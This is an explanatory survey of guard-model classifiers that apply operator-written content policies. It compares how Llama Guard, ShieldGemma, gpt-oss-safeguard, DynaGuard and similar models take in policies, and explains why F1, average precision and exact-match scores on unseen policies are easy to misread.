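# Safety classifiers that read a custom content policy, and how accurate they are on policies they were not trained on

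## What these classifiers do and what counts as an unseen policy

A guard model is a classifier that labels the messages or actions of users and AI systems as allowed or not allowed. It runs alongside a chatbot, an agent or a discussion platform. The operator is the organisation that deploys the classifier and writes its policy, which is the written text of what is and is not allowed. The operator also decides what happens to flagged content, which might, for example, be blocked or sent to a human moderator. A rule is a clause of the policy that content can break on its own, and a policy may have one rule or many.

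Operators want to forbid different things. *DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) points out that a medical service may need to block sexual content while letting patients talk about anatomy. It also mentions Air Canada, which was legally responsible for refunds that its chatbot had offered by mistake; the usual lists of harms don't include refunds. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) gives the examples of a video-game forum that wants to find posts about cheating and a review site that wants to find reviews that look fake. Policies can also depend on users' age, and OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) offers ready-made ones for products with teenage users.

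A fixed-category classifier, the older kind of guard model, is trained on thousands of examples labelled under one policy. It is not given the policy itself and learns what the forbidden examples have in common, so its verdict is a function *f*(*x*) of the content *x*. Changing the policy requires new labels and new training. A policy-reading classifier takes the policy *p* as a second input, so its verdict is *f*(*x*, *p*). Its developers train it on many different policies so that it applies whichever one it receives. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is a policy-reading classifier. Meta's Llama Guard looks similar because its list of categories is in an editable prompt, but Meta trained it on a single list, so it is a fixed-category classifier.

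An invented post on a game forum reads, "My aimbot still gets past the anti-cheat after Tuesday's patch, message me for a copy." A general safety policy that bans violence, hate, sexual content and help with weapons or drugs allows the post. A forum policy with the rule "Do not offer or request software that gives a player an unfair advantage" forbids it. A label flip is a case like this, where the same content changes from allowed to forbidden, or the reverse, because the policy changed. A classifier of the form *f*(*x*) receives only the post as input, so it gives the same answer for both policies and is wrong under one of them. On a test set made entirely of such pairs, it would score exactly 50% accuracy whatever answers it gave. *Case as Judge* (2026) describes a dataset of 50,000 social-media posts in which a change of policy alters the labels of 10,000.

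Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) define the task formally in *AdaGuard*, their paper on a guard model for AI agents. In their definition, a policy is an ordered list of rules, each with an identifier that has meaning only inside that policy. The correct answer is the set of rules for which the recorded interaction contains evidence of a violation. Small differences in a rule can change the correct answer. If an agent tries to delete a file and the tool returns an error, the agent has broken a rule against attempting deletions but not one against completing them.

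### How new a policy can be

An unseen policy is one whose rules or definitions the developers did not use in training the classifier. That covers cases of very unequal difficulty, which run roughly from mild to severe:

1. The same rule in other words. "Must not" becomes "is prohibited from", or an exception moves to the front of the document. The correct label stays the same, so every changed verdict is an error (apart from a model's ordinary run-to-run variation). Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, have three annotators certify that each rewrite keeps the meaning.
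2. A known category with a moved boundary. Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025), in *CoPE*, wrote versions of the same policy from very permissive to very strict, then made small edits such as taking one group off the list of those a hate-speech policy protects. Hoover and colleagues test both directions: some of their policies ban language that ordinary harm lists let through, others permit terms that those lists might catch.
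3. A new category of harm. A classifier that learned about weapons and drugs now has to judge harassment. In work on images, *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) trains on one policy and tests on others with different harmful concepts and category definitions.
4. A rule unrelated to harm. "Do not give discounts" is one of Hoover and colleagues' examples, and another requires the agent to give the customer a survey link at the end of every conversation. The second is odd for a harm classifier in a further way, since the violation consists of something missing.
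5. A framework of invented concepts, whose terms have no meaning outside the policy that defines them, as at the hardest level of the *SafePyramid* benchmark.

The order is only approximate. When a policy moves the boundary within a subject the classifier was trained on, that training favors the wrong answer for content between the old line and the new one. A rule about discounts doesn't conflict with what the classifier learned in training.

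How far an unseen policy is from the training policies matters as much as the type of novelty. Chakrabarti and colleagues tested CoPE on policy variations they had kept out of training, but in some subject areas they produced 15 to 25 variations of each starting policy, so the training data may have included variations close to the held-out ones. *UniGuard* (2026) reports that adding policies from the training portion of PolicyGuardBench, a benchmark of policy violations by web agents, to the training data raised the model's score on the test portion from 64.78 to 70.26. Gains on two other benchmarks were minor. An operator can therefore learn little from results on "unseen policies" without knowing what the training policies looked like.

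### The scores, and two ways to misread them

Suppose a test set holds 200 posts, of which 100 break the policy, and a classifier flags 90 posts, 72 of them rightly. Precision is the share of flags that are right: 72 out of 90, or 80%. Recall is the share of violations flagged: 72 out of 100, or 72%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, also write it in counts,

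F1 = 2*tp* / (2*tp* + *fp* + *fn*),

where *tp* is the number of violations flagged, *fp* the number of permitted items flagged and *fn* the number of violations missed. Here that is 144 / (144 + 18 + 28), or 76%. Permitted posts that the classifier correctly leaves alone appear nowhere in the formula. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, does count them.

These scores are computed from a yes or no for each item. Many classifiers also give a graded score, such as the probability of the word "unsafe", and the operator chooses the threshold above which to flag. Lowering the threshold raises recall and usually reduces precision. Average precision summarizes this tradeoff across all thresholds. *Threshold-free Evaluation of Medical Tests for Classification and Prediction* (2013) defines it as the area under the curve of precision plotted against recall, and papers on guard models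 often call it AUPRC. Random scores give a baseline equal to the share of violations in the test set, as *Precision-Recall Curve (PRC) Classification Trees* (2020) notes.

F1 has a less obvious floor. Write *b* for the share of violations in the test set. A classifier that flags everything has a recall of 100% and a precision of *b*, so

F1 = 2*b* / (1 + *b*).

When half the items are violations, flagging everything gives an F1 of 67%, while tossing a coin for each item gives about 50%. Lipton and colleagues prove that flagging everything maximizes expected F1 for an uninformed classifier. If *a* items are violations, making up a fraction *b* of the total, and the classifier flags *c* items at random, its expected F1 is 2*cb* / (*a* + *c*). This rises with *c*, so it is highest when every item is flagged.

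DynaBench, the test set that Hoover and colleagues built, has 543 conversations, of which 267 are violations, judging from the scores that Feng and colleagues report on it. Flagging all 543 would give an F1 of 65.9%, and the smallest DynaGuard model scored 65.2%. A model that flags nearly everything and a cautious one with high precision and middling recall can both get about this score, so F1 alone cannot distinguish them.

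An image benchmark in *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides a clearer case. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small general-purpose vision model, had an F1 of 65.9% but an accuracy of 50.0%, and it scored only 2.0 out of 100 on a measure that gives credit for handling label flips. These results would be expected from a model that flags nearly every image. The larger Qwen2.5-VL-7B had a higher accuracy of 54.5% but an F1 of 29.0%, so ranking the two by F1 would put the less accurate model well ahead.

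By contrast, exact match makes a classifier look less accurate than it is. It counts an item as correct only if the classifier judges every rule or policy applied to it correctly. OpenAI used it to test gpt-oss-safeguard with several policies in the prompt at once. Suppose a classifier judges each of ten policies with 93% accuracy, or about one error in fourteen verdicts, and its errors are independent. The chance that all ten verdicts on an item are right is 0.93^10, or about 48%, which a reader could mistake for coin-toss accuracy on each policy.

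The answer depends heavily on the assumption that errors are independent. Exact match would be 93% if all the errors fell on the same items, and 30% if no two errors fell on the same item. Without the accuracy per policy, an exact-match score is weak evidence of how well a classifier handles any one policy, and exact-match scores for different numbers of policies are not comparable.

### Why a lower score on a new policy is hard to interpret

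A guard model might have an F1 of 85% on the categories it was trained on and 65% on an operator's new policy. Poor generalisation may not explain the whole drop, because the two test sets usually differ in more than their policies.

The content may be harder to classify. A classifier that does well on single questions from users may do poorly on long conversations under any policy, including the one it was trained on.

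The share of violations may differ between test sets, and this alone can produce a large gap in F1. In *ToxicChat* (2023), a set of real user messages to a chatbot, 7.22% of items are toxic. OpenAI's moderation test set has 522 unsafe prompts out of 1,680, according to *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024). The table applies the F1 formula to these two sets and to DynaBench. Its last column is for a hypothetical classifier that flags 80% of violations and 10% of permitted items on all three sets.

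| Test set | Share of violations | F1 if everything is flagged | F1 of the imaginary classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 7% | 13% | 52% |
| OpenAI moderation set | 31% | 47% | 79% |
| DynaBench | 49% | 66% | 84% |

The classifier's score drops 32 points from the bottom row to the top, even though it gets no worse at telling violations from permitted items. Average precision also depends on how common violations are. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) reports an average precision of 0.945 on prompts from Meta's own data and 0.626 on ToxicChat. Some of that drop may well be a failure to adapt, but random scores would also drop, from roughly 0.48 to 0.07, because about 48% of the prompts in Meta's data are unsafe, compared with about 7% in ToxicChat.

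Measured accuracy also depends on the quality of the labels. If one label in ten is wrong, a classifier that applies the policy perfectly scores 90%. Chakrabarti and colleagues complain that most public benchmarks either do not disclose the guidelines their raters used or have guidelines that amount to something like "label hate speech". To test a policy-reading classifier on such a benchmark, someone has to write the policy after the labeling is done. *LPG* (2026), which presents another guard model of this type, did this for two well-known safety benchmarks, HarmBench and WildGuardTest, using the benchmarks' own categories. A classifier can lose points on such a test by following the written policy faithfully where the original raters applied a different standard. This can happen even when the categories match because, as Inan and colleagues observe, two policies may cover the same subject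 but set different thresholds for a violation.

The share of violations is the easiest of these differences to correct for. Changing it affects precision but not recall, as *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves* (2020) explains. An evaluator can therefore measure recall and the false alarm rate on each test set, then use them to calculate precision at any share of violations, as *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) recommends. This requires no new data, but it does not correct for differences in content or labels.

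The evaluator can remove differences in content by keeping the content the same and changing the policy. Song and colleagues pair each image with an average of 7.55 policy prompts. Feng and colleagues keep the record of what an agent did and change a permission, a threshold or an exception in the policy. If every item appears once under a policy that allows it and once under one that forbids it, the share of violations is also fixed at one half. Feng and colleagues also keep the policy and change what the agent did, which would expose a guard model that reacts to the policy and ignores the agent's conduct.

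Even when the test content stays the same, a less familiar policy may also be longer or more intricate. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) uses the same conversations at every level of difficulty, but the average policy grows from 16 rules to 33. If a classifier judged each rule with 97% accuracy, again with independent errors, the added length alone would lower its exact match from 61% to 37%.

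Unclear labels need to be checked against human judgment. Chakrabarti and colleagues only accept policies on which human raters reach an F1 of at least 0.9 with one another. This makes the labels trustworthy but excludes the vaguer rules that operators do write. Weng and colleagues keep the unclear cases and count them separately, with 150 items on which a strict and a lenient human reading agree and 150 on which the two readings differ.

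Song and colleagues found that people scored 88% on the part of the benchmark whose policies resemble the training policies and 90% on the part with held-out policies. The 7B version of PolicyShiftGuard, the guard model they trained, fell from 86.3% to 69.9%. Unclear labels are therefore a poor explanation for the model's 16-point drop. However, the two parts use mostly different images, and images that are easy for people may be hard for a model.

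PolicyShiftGuard-7B was trained from a Qwen2.5-VL model. Without that training, the 7B model of that family scored 54.5% on the familiar kinds of policy and 50.7% on the held-out kinds, so the held-out kinds were only slightly harder for it. Training added about 32 points on the familiar kinds and 19 on the held-out ones, so roughly three fifths of the gain carried over.

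## How the policy is given to the model and how the verdict is read

Suppose the game forum adds a rule on account trading, so that its policy reads:

1. Cheating software: do not offer or request software that gives a player an unfair advantage.
2. Account trading: do not offer to buy, sell or swap game accounts.

The post offering copies of an aimbot breaks rule 1 but not rule 2. Every guard model below is built on a language model and receives both the policy and the post as text. Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assign a probability to every possible next token. Developers usually get a verdict either by reading the answer the model writes or by looking up the probabilities of a few answer tokens, such as "yes" and "no". Only the second method gives the operator a score on which to set a threshold.

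### A list of categories in the prompt

Inan and colleagues built the Llama Guard prompt from four parts: a numbered list of forbidden categories, an instruction to assess either the user's messages or the chatbot's, the conversation, and the required output format. The operator applies the forum's policy by editing this prompt, which doesn't change the model's weights. They replace Meta's categories with "O1: Cheating software" and "O2: Account trading". The prompt works with category names alone, but the operator can add a description of what each category allows and forbids, and two to four examples of each. Inan and colleagues mix violations with permitted examples that resemble them. On the forum, a useful permitted example might be a post asking how the anti-cheat system detects aimbots.

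For the aimbot post, the correct output is "unsafe" on one line and "O1" on the next. The score is the probability that the first token is "unsafe", and Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B* describes the same method for the later version. This score covers the whole list of categories. Llama Guard writes the category codes only after "unsafe", and this scheme does not score them separately. An operator who wants a low threshold for cheating and a high one for account trading therefore has to send each post twice, with one category in the prompt each time. Inan and colleagues used such single-category prompts to measure accuracy on each category.

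This only works if the classifier ignores violations of categories missing from the prompt. Inan and colleagues trained for it by deleting categories from some prompts and relabeling an example as "safe" when they had deleted every category it violated. That taught the model to switch Meta's six categories on and off, which is very different from applying a definition it has never seen.

Llama Guard 4, Meta's latest version, keeps the design. Its prompt has the model assess only the last message from the user or the chatbot, according to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*. To catch a violation anywhere in a conversation, an operator therefore has to check each message as it arrives.

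Some rules, such as "Use no more than three sentences in a response", are awkward to treat as categories of unsafe content. To test Llama Guard on such rules, Hoover and colleagues added a single category called "Policy Violations" and explained in its description that breaking any rule of the policy counts as unsafe. With this workaround, the operator can't tell from the category code which rule the content broke.

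### One question per call

Google's ShieldGemma checks content against one guideline at a time, using a prompt that contains the content, the guideline, and a question asking whether the content violates it (*ShieldGemma*, 2024). The forum would write two guidelines, headed "No Cheating Software" and "No Account Trading", and send each post twice, once with each guideline. Google's team words guidelines differently for users and chatbots. A user's message "shall not contain or seek generation of" the forbidden content, while a chatbot "shall not generate" it.

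The prompt tells the model to begin with "Yes" or "No" and then reason step by step. Any such reasoning comes too late to affect the answer. The score comes from the first token:

score = (exp(LL(Yes)/*T*) + α) / (exp(LL(Yes)/*T*) + exp(LL(No)/*T*) + 2α)

LL is the log likelihood of a token, the logarithm of its probability. The developer chooses the temperature *T* and the constant α. Suppose "Yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "No" 0.2, with the rest spread over other tokens. With *T* = 1 and α = 0, the values Google's team used in its tests, the score is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. Raising *T* to 2 moves the score toward 0.5, to 0.63. The constant α matters most when the model gives neither answer much probability. If "Yes" has 0.006 and "No" 0.002, the score is still 0.75 without α, but 0.51 with α = 0.1.

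For an overall verdict, Google's team takes the highest score over all the harm types. An operator can do the same with custom rules, or set a separate threshold for each. Either way, more rules mean more calls and more false alarms. If each of 20 rules wrongly flags 2% of permitted posts, and these errors are independent, 33% of permitted posts get flagged under at least one rule. A longer policy may therefore need higher thresholds.

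Mistral's Shieldstral turns the rule itself into a question. As *Shieldstral* (2026) describes it, the prompt has three fields: an instruction that sets the context and strictness, a yes/no query, and the document to judge. The forum's query might be "Does this post offer or request software that gives a player an unfair advantage?" The model's raw outputs for the two answer tokens, *z*(yes) and *z*(no), give the score

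*s* = exp(*z*(yes)) / (exp(*z*(yes)) + exp(*z*(no))).

This is the ShieldGemma formula with *T* = 1 and α = 0, and the default threshold is 0.5. The operator can adjust strictness by moving the threshold or by changing the instructions, for example by telling the model to flag borderline cases. Moving the threshold changes how many posts are flagged but not how they rank by score, whereas new instructions can also change the ranking.

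About 30% of the queries in Shieldstral's image training data are inverted, as in "Is this image safe from violence?", where "yes" means that the image is fine. An operator who mixes both kinds of query has to flip the scores from one kind. The policy does not have to fit into the query, which is a single question, because the instruction field can hold a definition of unsafe content, according to Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral*.

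CoPE-B-A4B, from the company Zentropi, takes a whole policy document under the heading "POLICY" and the post under the heading "CONTENT". It outputs a single token, "1" if any of the policy's labels applies and "0" if none does. If the forum put both rules into one document, the aimbot post should get a "1", but the operator would not learn which rule the post broke. Zentropi's *CoPE-B-A4B* warns that policies that try to apply several labels at once will not succeed. An operator who needs a verdict for each rule has to write a separate policy and make a separate call for each one.

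The probability of the answer token can again serve as a score, but upgrading the model can change what gets flagged even if the policy stays the same. Zentropi tells customers who upgrade from the previous model to recalibrate their thresholds on labeled samples of their own traffic, because the new model puts more probability on its answers. It also advises them to revise their policies, since wording that worked best for the old model may not suit the new one.

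### Reasoning before the verdict

With gpt-oss-safeguard, the operator puts the policy in the system message, which holds standing instructions, and the post in the user message. The model writes a chain of thought and then the verdict. For the aimbot post, the reasoning might establish that an aimbot gives an unfair advantage and that the author is offering a copy. The operator can set the reasoning effort to low, medium or high, and higher settings generally produce more tokens, which adds cost and delay. OpenAI warns that the model only works correctly with harmony, OpenAI's message format.

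*GPT‑OSS‑Safeguard*, a tutorial that summarizes OpenAI's prompting advice, recommends a policy with instructions, definitions, lists of what violates it and what is safe, and four to six short examples near the boundary between the two. It advises against words like "generally" and "usually", which leave the verdict open.

The operator also specifies the form of the answer, which makes this design more flexible than any of the single-token ones. The answer can be a 0 or 1, or a choice between allowing, blocking and escalating to a human. Groq's *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* includes a sample policy that requires a decision and the reasoning as JSON, which other software can read. The forum could request the numbers of all the broken rules in one call. A prompt can also contain several complete policies, as in OpenAI's exact-match test.

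Mozilla.ai's documentation page *gpt-oss-safeguard* describes a software wrapper that asks the model to end with "VIOLATION" or "SAFE" and leaves the score field empty, because the model produces a verdict but no calibrated probability. An operator could use the probability of the last word as a score, but the model has already written its reasoning by then, so this mostly measures whether the verdict agrees with the reasoning. With no score threshold to adjust, an operator who wants fewer false alarms has to reword the policy, or run the model several times and flag content only when most runs find a violation.

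Free-text output may also lack a verdict. The Mozilla.ai wrapper then treats the content as a violation, which is safe but adds false alarms unrelated to the policy.

The chain of thought helps an operator find out why a rule produces wrong verdicts, but it is imperfect evidence. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) explains that the company did not directly train the content of the reasoning, so the reasoning can include invented material and language that does not reflect the policy in the prompt. If the chain of thought cites "the rule against hacking tools" on a forum with no such rule, the operator should be suspicious of the verdict, even if it is right.

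DynaGuard's prompt contains a list of rules and a dialogue. The model reasons before giving its verdict if the operator's software starts the output with a "think" tag, and gives the verdict immediately if the software starts it with an "answer" tag. With the "answer" tag, the operator can also add an "explanation" tag after the verdict. The explanation comes too late to improve the verdict, but Hoover and colleagues intend it to help a chatbot correct the reply that broke the rule.

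DynaGuard gives one label for the whole policy, which shows whether the chatbot broke any rule in any turn. An operator who wants to know which rule was broken has to read the explanation. According to *PolicyShiftGuard-3B*, Song and colleagues' guard model for images, PolicyShiftGuard, outputs "true" or "false", the number of the violated category if there is one, and a short reason. AdaGuard outputs the full set of broken rules. Under the forum's policy, a post offering an aimbot in exchange for a game account breaks two rules, so DynaGuard should give it a single failing label and AdaGuard should list both rule numbers.

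### Several questions in one pass

A model that answers one question per call needs many calls to check a policy with many rules, and a model that writes out its reasoning is slow for live chat. *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models* (Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak, 2026) describes a newer group of "decision models", which return scores for predefined answers and write no text. Musubi's PolicyLM is one of these, and it scores several categories in a single run of the network over the input.

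Baseten's *PolicyLM-1B* describes the input format of the smaller version. A marker introduces the context of the task, another marker precedes each category, and the content comes last. For the forum, each category would be a short name followed by its rule. The software reads the model's internal state at each category marker and turns it into a probability. Because the markers come before the content, this depends on an encoder, a network in which every position can use the text on both sides. The aimbot post might get a probability of 0.20 for cheating software and 0.03 for account trading.

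Whether a score of 0.20 counts as a violation depends on the threshold. Scores for custom policies are compressed toward the low end, so the developers supply a "balanced" threshold of 0.115 and a stricter one of 0.435, which flags less content. The corresponding thresholds for the built-in harm categories are 0.46 and 0.59. With a custom policy, the software compares the highest category score with the threshold, so the post above would be a violation at the balanced setting but allowed at the stricter one. An operator who set the threshold at 0.5, assuming it means "as likely as not", would miss many violations and might think the model had misunderstood the policy.

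Zentropi's CoPE-B-S1 also answers many policy questions in one pass and generates no output tokens. *Meet CoPE-B-S1* (Zentropi, 2026) describes how, when a prompt contains several questions, the answer to one can affect the answer to another. On the forum, an obvious case of cheating could raise the score for account trading. Zentropi trained the model to keep its answers independent, but still suggests rerunning low-confidence decisions on their own before a sensitive action such as suspending an account, so bundling the questions probably still reduces accuracy.

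The same problem may affect any design that puts several rules in one prompt, including Llama Guard's category list and gpt-oss-safeguard when it is given several policies. An operator can measure the effect by scoring the same posts with each rule alone and with all the rules together.

### Choosing the relevant policy first

An organization with dozens of policies may not want to give the model all of them for every item. *Jev-Guard* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) arranges policies in a tree and lets the model pick a path through it. The guard model reviews AI agents' actions before the agents carry them out. The tree has 85 nodes, 73 of them leaves, under four main branches: content, cybersecurity, privacy and legal compliance. Each leaf holds a task description, a policy, a list of labels with definitions, and the type of answer expected.

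At each node, the model scores the descriptions of the branches below and follows the highest-scoring branch, until it reaches a leaf. It then classifies the action under that leaf's policy. A small tree for the forum might split into "cheating" and "trading", with the labels "offers software", "requests software" and "neither" under "cheating".

The calling software has to state which kind of check it wants and, for legal and company policies, which law or policy applies. The model matches this request to a leaf and does not work out from the evidence alone which policies are relevant. Each request leads to only one leaf, so a post that offers an aimbot in exchange for an account needs two requests. If the model chooses the wrong leaf, it applies the wrong policy.

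Jev-Guard has two main ways of producing an answer. A safety head, a small output layer on top of the language model, gives the probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe". A candidate head scores whatever labels the leaf contains. If *h* is the model's internal state after reading the input, *W* a trained matrix and γ a trained positive number, the score of a label *c* is

*s*(*c*) = γ *v* · *e*(*c*), with *v* = norm(*W* *h*).

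Here norm scales a vector to length 1, and *e*(*c*) is the average of the label's token embeddings (the vectors that represent the tokens inside the model), also scaled to length 1. If the leaf allows only one label, the software returns the one with the highest score. If it allows several, the software converts each score into a number between 0 and 1 and returns every label that reaches 0.5, so it may return none. Another head handles ordered labels such as degrees of severity.

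Because the score depends on the label's text, an operator can add, rename or remove labels without retraining. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that a harmless rewording can also change the answer. The formula uses an average, which ignores word order, so "player threatens moderator" and "moderator threatens player" get practically the same score whatever the post contains. Operators should therefore choose labels that differ in their words.

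Hu and colleagues use a separate call to the same model to decide whether to allow an action, ask a human or block it. This call does not receive the leaf's policy or verdict. They separate the two decisions because an agent may have a legitimate task involving harmful material, such as saving a phishing email for an investigation. An operator who edits a rule in the tree therefore changes the diagnosis but not what the agent may do.

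RePolicy-4B, another guard model for agents, uses a simpler method for the same purpose. *RePolicy-4B* describes a prompt that contains the record of the agent's actions and only the titles of the policies. The model requests a policy's text by title, then writes a rationale and a verdict. The model picks the policy from the evidence, but a badly chosen title could keep it from reading the relevant rule.

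### How long a policy can be

The classifiers differ widely in how long a policy they accept and in what they return. Lengths below are in tokens unless marked otherwise. A classifier can accept inputs longer than its training length, but its performance on them is uncertain.

| Model | Policy in one call | Output | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard (2023) | List of categories | One label and score, plus codes of broken categories | 4,096 in training |
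| ShieldGemma | One guideline | One score | About 8,000 in training |
| Shieldstral | One question, with optional definitions | One score | 32,000 in training |
| CoPE-B-A4B | One policy document | One label and score | 256,000, including content |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | One or more policies | Any format the operator requests, without a score | Policies of about 10,000 workable |
| DynaGuard | List of rules | One label, with optional explanation | Up to 103 rules in training |
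| PolicyLM-1B | Categories with short rules | One score per category | 2,048, including content |
| Jev-Guard | One leaf of a tree | Safety label, plus one or more category labels or a severity | 16,384 in training |

A model may apply a policy poorly even if the policy fits in its context window. The gpt-oss-safeguard tutorial gives 400 to 600 tokens as the best policy length, a small fraction of what the model can take. FriendliAI, which hosts Shieldstral, lists a theoretical window of 256,000 tokens for it but recommends staying within the 32,000 used in training. With PolicyLM-1B, the policy and the content share 2,048 tokens, and Baseten advises writing one or two lines of rules per category, with the decisive clause first.

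How much computation a long policy adds depends on the order of the prompt. Suppose the forum's full policy runs to 2,000 tokens and a typical post to 50. Without reuse, the model processes 2,050 tokens for each post. If the policy comes first and never changes, the server can process it once, store the result and handle only about 50 new tokens per post. Zentropi built its serving software for CoPE-B-S1 around this kind of reuse. ShieldGemma's prompt puts the content before the guideline, so a server can reuse a long conversation across many guidelines but cannot reuse a guideline across many posts. Jev-Guard avoids long inputs by loading only one leaf's policy, but it needs a pass for each level of the tree and one more for the review.

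### Accepting a new policy and being trained to follow one

All these prompts accept the forum's two rules. That says little about whether the rules determine the verdict.

Llama Guard remains a fixed-category classifier in its latest version. On its page for Llama Guard 4, Meta tells developers that they can customize the categories and their descriptions to adapt the model's behavior, but gives no accuracy figures for doing so. According to NVIDIA's description of the model, it learned to predict labels for a set of categories based on the MLCommons safety taxonomy, an industry list of hazards, plus one for abuse of code interpreters. In a discussion thread titled *Llama Guard 2 with custom categories not producing good outputs*, one of that version's developers wrote that synthetic training data had made it better at adapting to other content-moderation taxonomies, but that its ability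 to generalize could still be limited for categories far from the usual ones. The suggested remedies included further fine-tuning on the custom categories, which a custom prompt was supposed to make unnecessary. ShieldGemma is also a fixed-category classifier, since its training covered six harm types with set definitions.

CoPE, DynaGuard, Shieldstral and gpt-oss-safeguard are all classifiers that read a policy, but some were trained on much more varied data than others. DynaGuard's training set has 40,000 policies covering a wide range of business rules, while Shieldstral's many millions of examples are mostly about kinds of harm.

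A classifier that accepts a custom policy may still give it little weight. PolicyLM-1B has a mode for custom policies and returns a score for each category, but Baseten warns that it "decides mostly from the content itself" and that editing one clause will not reliably flip the verdict. If the forum added an exception for aimbots used in single-player games, the scores might barely change. Before deployment, an operator can test a new clause by writing a few posts it should allow and scoring them with and without the clause.

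## Developers' own tests of Llama Guard, ShieldGemma and gpt-oss-safeguard

When Meta, Google and OpenAI released these models, each published accuracy figures on the same two public test sets, OpenAI's 2022 moderation set and ToxicChat, which both cover familiar harms. In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) labeled the moderation set under eight categories: sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment, plus severe subcategories of the first three. *ToxicChat* labels each message as toxic or not, based on a general definition of undesired content.

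Neither set has a rule about discounts or cheating software. At most, they can test a known harm with a somewhat different boundary, or a harm closely related to a known one.

### Llama Guard on Meta's categories and on OpenAI's

In 2023 Inan and colleagues at Meta built Llama Guard by training Llama2-7b, a general-purpose language model, on six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, weapons, drugs, self-harm and criminal planning. An in-house red team, which normally tries to provoke models into misbehaving, labeled 13,997 prompts and responses, and the researchers held back a random quarter of them for testing. To test the model on public datasets, they replaced Meta's categories in the prompt with each dataset's own categories, briefly described but without examples.

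The table shows average precision on users' messages. For comparison, it includes two services with fixed categories. OpenAI's moderation API was trained using the same taxonomy as the moderation set, and Perspective API is an older tool for detecting toxic comments.

| Classifier | Meta's test set | OpenAI moderation set | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 0.945 | 0.847 | 0.626 |
| OpenAI moderation API | 0.764 | 0.856 | 0.588 |
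| Perspective API | 0.728 | 0.787 | 0.532 |
| Random scores | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.07 |

Llama Guard's three scores are 89%, 78% and 60% of the way from random to perfect. This measure roughly corrects for the different baselines, and Llama Guard still does best on its own categories.

On the moderation set, Llama Guard scored within 0.009 of the classifier that OpenAI had trained on that taxonomy. Inan and colleagues take this as a sign of high adaptability. However, in their tests Llama Guard scored 0.837 on the same set even without an adapted prompt, and supplying OpenAI's categories added only 0.010, probably because the two taxonomies have so much in common. Adding two to four examples per category helped more, raising the score to 0.872, higher than that of OpenAI's classifier.

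The overall score is also a lenient test of policy reading, because a classifier gets full credit for flagging a violent post as hateful. Inan and colleagues also scored each of OpenAI's categories separately, and the results were lower. Meta's categories do not separate hate, hateful threats and violence, and include no specific guidance on harassment, graphic violence or sexual content involving minors. Adding examples to the prompt narrowed the gaps here too.

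The clearest results on categories missing from a classifier's training concern OpenAI's API, which has no category for weapons or drugs. On Meta's test prompts, the API's average precision was 0.035 for weapons and 0.085 for drugs, while Llama Guard scored 0.798 and 0.944. When scoring the API, Inan and colleagues compared each category only with harmless prompts, so the API did hardly better than random scores, which would give about 0.02 for weapons and 0.07 for drugs. This is unsurprising because the API cannot read a policy, but it shows how much a classifier that can read one could gain on a missing category. Meta could have measured this gain by leaving weapons out of Llama Guard's training and then describing the category in the prompt, but Inan and colleagues report no such experiment.

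Meta measured how much labeled data Llama Guard needs to learn a new taxonomy by fine-tuning it on 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of ToxicChat's training data and doing the same with the original Llama2-7b. Llama Guard trained on 20% of the data performed about as well as Llama2-7b trained on all of it. If Meta used the published split, which puts half of the 10,166 messages in the training set, that 20% is about 1,000 messages, of which about 70 are toxic.

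Training on one taxonomy therefore made another easier to learn. Some of this advantage may have come from earlier training on the answer format, since Llama2-7b produced only malformed answers before fine-tuning. Once the model has trained on labels for a policy, the experiment also no longer tests its accuracy on an unseen policy.

Meta tested Llama Guard 3 on the MLCommons taxonomy, which later versions follow, and on internal data. In the model's documentation, which Microsoft reproduces, Meta acknowledges that a guard model should do better on a test set whose policy matches its own. One user of Llama Guard 2 reported in the discussion thread *Llama Guard 2 with custom categories not producing good outputs* that the model kept answering "safe" for content that clearly violated a custom category. A badly built prompt could explain this, but Meta's test results give no reason to expect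 better performance on custom categories.

### ShieldGemma and OpenAI's definitions

Google's team trained ShieldGemma in 2024 on 10,500 examples, most of them synthetic, and tested it on 4,500 more from the same source. Of the six harm types in training, the team reported results for the four it had targeted, which were sexual content, hate speech, harassment and dangerous content. The average precision figures in *ShieldGemma* show no general drop outside Google's own data:

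| Model size | Google's prompts | Google's responses | OpenAI moderation set | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 0.887 | 0.802 | 0.887 | 0.778 |
| 9B | 0.894 | 0.817 | 0.907 | 0.782 |
| 27B | 0.883 | 0.806 | 0.886 | 0.811 |

The 9B model did slightly better on OpenAI's moderation set than on Google's own prompts. The share of violations can't explain this, because a higher share raises the score, and about 41% of Google's test examples are violations, compared with 31% of OpenAI's.

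Google's team tested ShieldGemma on the moderation set with OpenAI's original definitions in the prompt. These policies were new to ShieldGemma only in their wording and boundaries. Sexual content, hate, violence and harassment all had counterparts in its training. Self-harm came closest to a new category, but Google's definition of dangerous content already included harming oneself and instructions for suicide. The team merged all the categories into one verdict, so there is no separate score for self-harm. The team did not report a run with ShieldGemma's own definitions on this set, so it is unknown how much OpenAI's definitions contributed to its score, whereas they added 0.010 to Llama Guard's.

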